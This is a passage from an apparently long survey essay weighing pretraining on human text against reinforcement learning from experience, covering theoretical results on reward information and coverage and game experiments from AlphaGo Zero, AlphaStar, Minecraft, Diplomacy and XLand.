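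Solomonoff's result also covers only prediction. A perfect predictor of human text would assign every human mistake its proper probability, without giving right answers extra weight. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. At least in theory, then, the ideal agent uses both prediction and reward, and it starts with a preference for simple programs and no human text.

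### How much one attempt can teach

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get from pass/fail rewards and from text. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 provides at most about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model already knows how common each token is. If the model can also use the preceding text, the figure is about 3 bits, which Ord takes as typical for most of pretraining.

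A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, which Ord thinks developers want to train on next, it receives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that RL on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

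He lists several caveats. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either case. A reward with many levels could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also more valuable than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, whereas a lot of pretraining goes into learning the exact wording of hasty forum comments.

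Choosing the right strategy out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. If a pretrained model already has that strategy, a few dozen well-chosen attempts could be enough to identify it. A chemistry textbook contains millions of bits, so learning its contents at one bit per attempt would take millions of attempts. The small amount of information in pass/fail rewards is therefore a serious objection to using them to teach a model broad knowledge, but a much weaker objection to using them to refine what it already knows.

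This limit is also a weaker argument against learning from experience in general. AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a training target at every position, which is as dense a signal as text gives, and Sutton's proposed agent would learn from everything it senses. The limit applies fully to the way developers now train language models, with very long attempts that are judged only once, at the end.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes what RL teaches narrow. He argues that RL can take a single skill far past the human level but generalises poorly. DeepMind hoped that training its system on one Atari game would help it play others, but the training usually hindered it. Ord's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bit count. The narrowness could instead come from the range of the training material, since pretraining text covers thousands of subjects, while those RL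 systems practised one game at a time. Separating the two explanations would require applying RL to a similarly wide range of tasks.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that developers must increase RL computation 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in the computation a model uses to answer. A constant shortage of bits could not explain such slow progress, because it would multiply the computation needed for every improvement by the same factor. The shortage would have to get worse during training, as it might if attempts keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on RL scaling.

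### What a starting policy is worth

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the system learns whether it succeeded only at the end. If each step is right with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability p²⁰, so the first success takes 1/p²⁰ attempts on average. The table also shows how many single steps the system would have to try if something checked each step before the system moved on.

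| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Attempts expected, with feedback only at the end | Single steps expected, with feedback after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 1 million | 40 |
| 0.9 | about 12% | about 8 | 22 |

No amount of computing power will provide 10⁴⁰ attempts. Raising the chance of success per step from 0.01 to 0.9 through pretraining would turn a hopeless search into an easy one, which is Patel's argument in numbers. The last column shows the other side's answer, that with feedback along the way, even a very poor starting policy succeeds in a few thousand steps. Games between equally weak opponents provide similar feedback. Without it, a beginner stays stuck, as did agents that explored the video game Minecraft from scratch.

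Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a more general version. They count two costs separately: how often the learner asks for a reward, and how many responses it has to draw from the model. They measure the quality of the starting point by its coverage coefficient

C = max π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives response y to prompt x, π\* is the best policy, and the maximum is over all prompts and responses. C is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the pretrained model to get a good one by chance.

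They find that a learner can learn from few rewards even if C is enormous, as long as it chooses carefully which responses to have scored. But in the worst case, any algorithm in their setting has to draw roughly C responses, unless it asks for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses. A poor starting model therefore increases the computing time needed more than the feedback needed. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses and, in its first phase, asks for rewards only when two responses differ in a way that the pairs already scored do not capture.

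Foster and colleagues also have a result that corresponds to the last column of the table. A best policy that makes each token at most twice as likely as the starting model does can make a whole response of H tokens 2ᴴ times as likely, which is about a million for H = 20, as in the table's middle row. The amount of computation their algorithm needs depends on the smaller, per-token figure. The algorithm must be able to return to a partly finished solution and explore from there, and the best policy must have a simple token-by-token form.

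The results have important limits. The learner is about as simple as a network in which training changes only the last layer. The worst case has one prompt and one hidden good response, so nothing the learner finds along the way brings it closer, whereas in self-play almost everything does. The objective also penalizes moving away from the starting model. That makes sense for improving a language model, but it means we can learn little from the theorems about a system that builds its abilities from random weights.

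Why would predicting text produce good coverage in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile

Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where y is a response from the training distribution π_D and π̂ is the trained model. It is the share of responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a smaller value is better. Suppose a certain solution has a probability of 0.1 in the data and 0.0001 in the model. The ratio is 1,000, so the model fails to cover the solution at N = 100 but covers it at N = 10,000.

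Best-of-N is a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for it to work. They also prove that next-token prediction improves the profile, and can do so faster than it improves the loss. A response whose probability is N times too low adds log N to the loss, so a model with many such responses can't be the best fit to the data.

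The loss can also be very high even when coverage is good. Suppose an answer occurs once in 10,000 cases and is missing from the training sample. The model may give it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite, even though the model fails to cover only one case in 10,000.

The reverse can happen too. Chen and colleagues trained models to reason about graphs, which are networks of points and links. As training went on, the models' distribution kept getting closer to that of the data, but coverage sometimes got worse. Models with lower loss sometimes did worse at best-of-N. This complicates Pachocki's view that better prediction is the source of everything that comes later, although the experiment was small and nobody knows how often this happens in the largest models.

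The main assumption is that the training data contains good solutions reasonably often, say one time in ten. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for problems that no text solves, which are the problems Silver and Sutton care about most. The 20-step example suggests a partial way around this. Each step of an entirely new proof can still resemble something in a textbook, and a text-trained model then has a fair chance at every step. The model would still be unable to find a solution that depends on one truly unfamiliar step. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows the minimal conditions for RL to succeed, and experiments will have to determine whether it finds solutions that the base model practically never produces.

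### Whether an imitator can beat its teachers

A text predictor learns from what people did in the situations they encountered. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would encounter. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to εT² rather than εT.

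With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, a learner makes one mistake on average if it always recovers and about 37 if it never does. Ross and Bagnell later showed, with Geoffrey Gordon, that in many tasks mistakes again grow linearly with the number of steps if the learner acts for itself and the expert then says what to do in the situations it reached. This method adds the learner's own experience but still relies on a human teacher.

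Errors are easier to recover from in text than in this worst case, because people write about their mistakes and how they fixed them, and a model that detects an error can often go back and correct it. Still, the analysis gives a good reason to expect pure imitation to do worse as tasks get longer, and even a modest amount of practice to help.

An imitator can nevertheless outplay everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to continue the written records of chess games, drawn from about a billion games on the website Lichess. The models were not given the board or the rules. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. In matches against the chess engine Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned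 from.

The result depends on how the model chooses its moves. If it picks them in proportion to its probabilities, it plays like a different random member of the crowd at each turn. Zhang and colleagues prove that its average score then can't exceed that of the best player. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest move, acts like a majority vote. If, in some position, every player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise blunders in various ways, the vote finds it every time, compared with 60% for picking in proportion.

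This works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them share a misconception, the vote reproduces it. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on less varied games did not outperform the players they learned from. They also prove that an imitator can outperform a group of experts who each know one area and guess in all the others, which is closer to the situation of a language model trained on text from many fields. Both proofs assume that data is unlimited and that each expert is equally likely to be the one answering.

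So Silver and Sutton are wrong if they mean that a system trained on human data can never do better than the people who produced it. But a vote can only pick a move that a good share of the players already favour, so a move that none of them would have considered has to come from another source. The improvement stops once the vote has filtered out the players' individual errors, and a rating of 1500 is still a long way below master level.

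### How self-play can teach anything

Learning without human data raises a puzzle of its own. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several board games, starts from the rules of a game and a training algorithm, and both fit into a short program. By the standard definitions, running a program adds practically no information. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A calculation f can increase it by no more than the length of f itself, plus a constant c:

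K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Yet AlphaZero has megabytes of weights and plays superhuman chess after training. The same inequality seems to imply that synthetic data is worthless, since it is only computed from data the developer already had.

Finzi and colleagues answer that these definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer the rules of chess already settle which move is best in every position. Everyone else has to do the work, and the results are news to them. They therefore put a time limit T into the description-length formula. Among all programs P that run within the limit, let P\* be the one that minimises

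|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the program's length and the other term is the average number of bits needed for the data X once one has the program. The length of P\* is what they call the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract. The bits that remain count as random for that observer, even if a faster one could predict them. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and the final loss.

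They tested the idea on cellular automata by training a network to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 applications of a fixed rule. The network learned rule 15 quickly, and there was little more to find. It made no progress on rule 30, because the results looked random to it. On rule 54, its loss fell slowly for a long time as it picked up more structure. The three rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can therefore create something worth learning, but most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to compute. The same difficulty applies to Cowsik and colleagues' program generator.

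Predicting data can also be harder than generating it. In another of their experiments, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network was given the table with some parts missing. The program only had to look up the probabilities, but the network also learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Similarly, a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, whereas the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. A model may therefore learn skills from a text that the writer didn't use to produce it.

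Epiplexity seems to have some connection with generalisation. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess records that gave the moves and then the final board, and others on records that gave the final board first. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder, and it led to both higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks given the board first matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, text had the highest estimated epiplexity, above chess games and images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Text's high epiplexity could help explain why pretraining on it carries over to so many other tasks, so the theory that explains self-play also supports the choice of text.

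Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. A network could learn a lot about cellular automata and still be no help in medicine. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse, a problem known as model collapse.

Another classical result that still holds is that nothing one calculates from data X can carry more information about a fact W in the world than X does. Good chess moves follow from the rules, so a computer can find them by itself. But whether a new drug works usually does not follow from anything already written down, and if the existing data leaves the question open, someone has to give the drug to patients. This is a more exact form of Sutton's objection to synthetic data, and it applies equally to a text-trained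 model that only reasons and to a system that practises only on problems it makes up.

### Where the theory stops

None of these results compares the two routes on open-ended tasks. A theorem that did so would need a definition of an open-ended task, and there is no agreed one. It would also need to account for how far practice on easy problems raises the chance of solving slightly harder ones, which all of the work above either leaves out or fixes in advance. In the 20-step example, this effect could make the difference between 10⁴⁰ attempts and a few thousand steps. If every skill brings the next one within reach, human text only saves time, but if the gaps between skills are wide, a system that starts with nothing will never learn the harder ones.

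The answer depends on the tasks and the learner, so researchers have to measure it. This is easiest in games, because the same kind of learner can train on them with or without human data.

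## Games in which the same kind of learner was trained with and without human data

In a game, researchers can keep the network and the learning algorithm, remove the human data, and see what changes. DeepMind did this with Go in 2017 and with StarCraft II in 2019, and others have since done it with Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy. The human data in these experiments is recorded play rather than text, so the experiments test whether starting by imitating people helps, which is only part of what a language model gets from its training.

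### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, between −1 and +1, of who will win. Its weights are random at first, so both outputs are noise. Training then repeats a loop, which Silver and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined.
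2. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. The network trains on positions from recent games to predict both the search's preferences and the winner.
6. If the updated network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, it takes over the job of generating games.

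Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is how many times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After 99 simulations, the search has tried A 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B nine times, with an average of 0.20. U is about 0.07 for A and 0.10 for B, so the totals are 0.17 and 0.30 and the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it will end up with most of the simulations, and the network will learn to give such moves a probability above 0.1. The next search then starts with better probabilities and uses fewer simulations on bad moves.

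The loop can start from random weights because every game ends and the rules then determine the winner. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end, then use those judgements to learn about earlier ones. After three hours of training, the program greedily captured stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it understood the basics of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play, and later dropped one for a previously unknown variation. In terms of the 20-step example, Go turned out to be a task in which learning each skill makes it possible to learn the next.

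### What the human games were worth in Go

For the controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players, using records of amateur games from an online Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the network trained by three days of self-play. But the self-play network was better at predicting who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. It also played much better, overtaking the human-trained network within 24 hours.

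This shows that a system that predicts human moves better doesn't necessarily play better. The imitator got no RL afterwards, though, so the result doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master is a closer match to today's language models. It used the same RL algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started by imitating human games. A version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days beat Master by 89 games to 11. Its Elo rating was 5,185 to Master's 4,858, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. But Master also used hand-designed features of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games.

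AlphaGo Zero's best-known result, its 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, is even less informative about the value of human data. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new network designs on the same self-play games and found that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. Those changes would have made the new program far stronger with or without human games.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" concludes that learning from scratch takes only a few hours longer than learning from human experts. That is true of elapsed time, but not of computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run required some 1.6 trillion network evaluations, or about a thousand for every position on which the network then trained. Using existing records of human games would have required none of the computation spent on generating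 these games.

Later programs have strengthened the case for self-play in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in full in 2018, used nearly the same self-play loop for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves, so it did not need the rules for its search, though it still needed the real game to practise on.

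### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time and sees only part of the map. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game. DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019, and it used human data throughout its training.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained by reinforcement learning against a "league" of past and present versions of itself. This stage penalized it for moving away from the imitation policy and sometimes gave it extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player had constructed buildings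 and units.

To see what each of these was worth, they ran smaller experiments that added them one at a time.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" bot scores 418. So the agent that learned from scratch was worse than the weakest opponent that comes with the game.

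Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why exploration is so hard with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so RL will make it less likely to try again. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of thousands of actions. An agent that has imitated people can already perform roughly the right actions.

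In the middle rows, RL added only 84 points to the imitation policy when the human games served just as a starting point. Keeping the agent close to human play while it learned added another 380. Human data seems to have helped mainly by stopping the agent from abandoning strategies before it had learned to use them well.

But the score of 149 is weaker evidence against self-play than it appears. The experiment covered a single map and match-up, and each run stopped after 10 billion steps. The researchers had also chosen the network design by how well it imitated people, which doesn't favour an agent trained without imitation. With more training, or an algorithm built for exploring from scratch, the agent without human data might have done much better. Later work has shown that other ways of training on recorded games can produce stronger agents than plain imitation. Mathieu and colleagues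 (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, applied RL to a fixed collection of human games, with no new play during training, and report winning 90% of games against AlphaStar's imitation policy.

OpenAI Five, from the same period, is the main evidence that a program can learn a game of this complexity without human examples. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, and it learned entirely through self-play. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players. They add that the developers helped it by simplifying some rules, limiting the choice of characters and hard-coding parts of the agent's behaviour.

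OpenAI Five's rewards were handcrafted too. Because a game of Dota 2 is so long, the developers rewarded intermediate successes, such as earning gold and killing opponents, as well as winning. People who understood the game had to decide what counted as progress, so human knowledge entered the system through the rewards rather than through examples. OpenAI did not train a matching agent on human games, so the result shows that learning from scratch can work in Dota 2, but not that it works better than learning from human games.

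Jakub Pachocki, whose defence of the text route appeared earlier, has also worked on this approach. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), he and Szymon Sidor set the project's research direction throughout.

### Minecraft, with and without human video

Minecraft has no opponent. A player starts in a large, randomly generated world and can gather materials to make better and better tools. Diamonds are a popular research target because getting them requires a long chain of steps, starting with collecting wood.

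In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) started with about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer a player's actions from video. They then labelled the online videos with the inferred actions and trained a second network on them to predict the player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token.

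They then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Every agent got a reward for each item it obtained along the way. The agent that started with random weights received almost no reward in about 1.3 million attempts and never learned to collect logs reliably. Cutting a log from a tree takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, even for a player already facing the tree. If an agent randomly chooses "attack" half the time, its chance of choosing it 60 times in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

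The video-trained agent got much further. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but never to smelt the ore into iron. Baker and colleagues think the agent was too unlikely to try smelting on its own for RL to reinforce it, which fits the theory about coverage. They solved this by training the network further on videos of the early game before starting RL. The resulting agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of attempts and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal collected diamonds in 15% of attempts and made the pickaxe in 12%.

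As in StarCraft, starting from human data wasn't enough. Without a penalty for moving away from the video-trained policy, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while RL was improving the earlier steps, before it was ever rewarded for making one.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., Nature, 2025) describes Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, a result that had seemed out of reach in 2022. Dreamer uses its own experience to train a world model, like the one in Sutton's proposed agent, and improves its policy by practising inside that model, so it learns far more from each hour of play than methods that learn only from rewards.

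However, Dreamer played an easier version of the game. It could craft an item with a single command, whereas Baker's agents had to drag items around a menu with a mouse. Blocks also broke faster, which made chopping down a tree much easier. Like Baker's agents, Dreamer received rewards for milestones on the way to a diamond. The two results are therefore compatible. Human data isn't necessary for finding diamonds, but nobody has shown that Dreamer could find them from scratch with a mouse and keyboard.

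The Dreamer researchers turned to human data for the harder version. Dreamer 4, presented later in 2025, learned its world model from recordings of people playing, including those Baker and colleagues had paid for. It then practised only inside that model, never in the actual game, and obtained diamonds with mouse and keyboard controls, though rarely. It therefore combined the two routes, learning how the world works from human examples and what to do there through RL.

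### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

Training without human data can also produce an agent that is very good at the wrong version of the game. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. Attacks usually need support, often from another player's units, so players have to cooperate while competing. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

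Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* through self-play, with neither human games nor handcrafted rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, nearly all of them useless, so DORA started from actions that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and checked whether the result was better. This worked far better than trying actions at random.

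DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, scoring 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained it on the seven-player game and tested it against programs that had learned from human games. In each match, one copy of an agent played six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

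| The single player | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot (human games plus search) | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA (self-play from scratch) | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent (human games, then self-play) | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot also did terribly when surrounded by DORAs, so DORA's poor results among SearchBots were not simply due to weakness. Each agent did badly among players with different habits. For example, two players who could profitably attack a third must agree on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works, but a player who expects the wrong one gets no support. This problem arose even between separately trained versions of DORA. When Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, a single DORA scored only 3% to 8% against six copies from the other run.

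The human-start agent did well against SearchBot, which suggests that human games had steered self-play towards conventions that human-like players share. But Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that self-play still drifts away from those conventions if human data provides only the starting point. Their remedy was to keep a human-like policy as an anchor. Each player in the simulated games maximises

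u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards human play. With the other players' behaviour held fixed, the best policy gives an action a probability proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score.

Suppose action A has an expected score of 0.30, but people choose it only 1% of the time, while action B has an expected score of 0.25 and people choose it half the time. If these are the only two actions under consideration, a player with λ = 0.1 chooses A about 3% of the time, and a player with λ = 0.01 chooses it about 75% of the time. A player with a large λ therefore behaves like a person, while one with a small λ departs from human habits when that raises its expected score enough. During training, the new agent, Diplodocus,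 faced simulated players with a range of λ values, and in actual games it used a low one. It predicted human-like behaviour from the other players while it played to win.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, one program played six anonymous humans in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all players with more than two games. Human data did more here than speed up learning, because more self-play would not have taught DORA which conventions people use.

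### When self-play works

Go, chess and shogi have several things in common that make learning from scratch easier:

- Exact rules mean that the simulated game is the real one, so whatever works in training works in a match.
- Cheap simulation makes millions of games affordable. Even for StarCraft II, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches in parallel for each agent it was training.
- A clear winner provides a reward that nobody has to design. OpenAI Five and the Minecraft agents needed handcrafted ones.
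- Only two players take part, and one's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is called "two-player zero-sum".

The last condition has a mathematical basis. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, some strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent. An agent that has found this strategy doesn't need to know how people play, because no human style can beat it in the long run. With more players, or with shared interests, this guarantee disappears. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example in their 2022 paper, since agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with infinite computing power.

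This is a problem for the purest form of the experience route, because most useful work involves other people. An agent could learn human conventions by interacting with humans, but that would be slow, and text already contains many of them. Researchers have also tried to train cooperative agents, without human data, to adapt to people. According to the same paper, these methods have had some success in simplified settings but not in large games. The condition does have an exception in six-player poker, where self-play produced superhuman players, but people in that game mostly compete and have little reason to cooperate.

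StarCraft II more or less meets all four conditions, yet self-play from scratch failed there. In theory, self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game given enough memory and computation, but that may be more than anyone has. Success in practice seems to depend on whether small changes in behaviour tend to bring small improvements. In Go, a slightly better move wins slightly more games, whereas the first clumsy attempts to use aircraft in StarCraft lose games.

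Self-play can also stall when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because an agent may keep moving from one to the next without improving. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this by having AlphaStar play many of its past versions, along with "exploiter" agents trained to find its weaknesses. Such measures help, but they are further evidence that self-play takes more engineering in games less orderly than Go.

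### Why a superhuman player is not evidence of breadth

AlphaGo Zero's network can't take in a chess position. Its input is a 19 × 19 grid of stones, and its output is a choice among 361 points and a pass. The algorithm is far more general, as AlphaZero showed, but AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, each trained from scratch. A general learning method is an achievement, but a general system could also use what it learned in one game to learn the next one faster.

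Even within a single game, an agent may be superhuman only in the situations that come up in self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the superhuman two-player DORA, and the opponent won 90.5% of games. They note that this isn't necessarily surprising, because in a game with hidden simultaneous moves it is much easier to exploit a fixed opponent than to become unexploitable.

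*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in Go that is harder to explain away. The researchers trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, the engine that later supplied LoGos's training moves. Their best attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into a strange position with a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to notice that the ring was about to be captured. People have learned to use the same attack. A strong human player would normally see the danger, so millions of games of self-play had not taught KataGo something quite basic.

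Imitation tends to fail in the opposite way. Before any RL, Baker's video-trained Minecraft network could already swim, hunt animals, search villages for supplies and build pillars to climb, though nobody had chosen these skills for it to learn. But it wasn't good at the game. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the people the researchers had hired made 5.44. Human data had given it a wide range of skills, but it needed RL on a specific goal to become skilful.

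To find out whether experience alone can produce broad ability, researchers would have to train one agent from scratch on a huge variety of games, as DeepMind did with XLand, and then test it on games it had never seen.

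## Agents and networks trained on many artificial tasks without human text

Researchers proposed systems that invent their own problems long before anyone had the computing power to try this at scale. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a problem solver that starts from scratch and keeps looking for the simplest problem it can't yet solve. The program searches over pairs of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts a pair only if the unchanged solver fails at the new task and the changed solver can do both that task and everything learned before. It tries the pairs that need the least computing time and memory first, so the early tasks are easy.

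This rules out catastrophic forgetting by definition, but the check takes a lot of computation. After 10,000 tasks, the program must confirm that all 10,000 earlier solutions still work after a change. The acceptance rule also doesn't require a task to be useful for anything else. Schmidhuber argues that ordinary solvers tend to generalise beyond the tasks they invented, so their growing collection of skills should help with problems that people set.

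*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating the whole design of general AI. An "AI-generating algorithm" would learn the network's structure, the learning algorithm and the environments to train in. Clune pointed to Darwinian evolution as a simple algorithm that produced human intelligence. Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it had billions of years and a whole planet, so it is weak evidence that people could repeat the process with far fewer resources. Clune argued that either his approach or the usual one, in which people design the parts by hand, could produce general AI first.

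### Keeping tasks that are neither solved nor hopeless

The systems that researchers later built share a loop:

1. Generate a task, often by changing an earlier one.
2. Let the agent attempt it several times to see how often it succeeds.
3. Keep the task if the agent succeeds sometimes but not always.
4. Train on the tasks kept, and repeat.

A simple score for the third step is

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a task that the agent solves half the time, about 0.01 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and zero for one it always or never solves. A score of zero marks a task from which GRPO would learn nothing, so the filter avoids wasting attempts on it.

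POET, which Clune and colleagues at Uber AI Labs presented in 2019, used an early version of the loop. Its agents were two-legged robots in a two-dimensional world, and its tasks were obstacle courses. The program made new courses by changing the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. It discarded courses that were too easy or too hard for the current agents, and gave priority to those least like the courses it already had. It also regularly tested each agent on the other courses. If an agent did better on a course than the one already training there, the program moved it to that course.

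POET solved courses on which direct training failed, including the hardest ones, where the same learning algorithm got stuck when it started from scratch. An agent sometimes had to learn a skill on a different course first, and it was hard to predict which one. This supports the idea that self-made tasks can help an agent learn skills it can't learn directly. But POET produced a separate specialist for each course, and the courses differed only in a few measurements.

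### One agent, millions of games

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, tested breadth much more directly. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects, other players and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as standing near a purple cube or keeping an opponent out of sight. DeepMind trained five generations of agents with RL, without human demonstrations. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion training steps. A filter like the one above chose the tasks, and its settings changed as the agents improved.

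DeepMind then tested the agents on tasks it had held out of training. The agents earned at least some reward on all but a handful of the generated tasks, and people found that handful impossible too. They could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not in the training set. In unfamiliar situations they often used the crude but general strategy of moving objects around until something worked. With a little extra training, they learned some new games on which an agent starting from scratch made no progress.

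Earning some reward is a weak test of skill, though, and the new games used the same objects, physics and types of goal as the old ones. XLand therefore showed that experience alone can produce a broad range of skills within a world that people have designed, but not that those skills carry over to a different kind of world.

AdA, DeepMind's 2023 follow-up, was trained to learn quickly from a few attempts. Its version of XLand had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, and the agent had several attempts at each task to work them out by experimenting. Its weights did not change between attempts, so it had to keep what it learned in memory, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in a conversation. Training gave AdA a way of experimenting, which is more useful than a fixed set of skills. On new tasks that people had designed, it improved within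 minutes, at a pace similar to that of human players.

AdA's world had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but that count is a poor measure of their variety. Twenty independent choices with 100 options each give 10⁴⁰ combinations, all of which might test the same few abilities. A library of school textbooks covers far more subjects with far fewer items.

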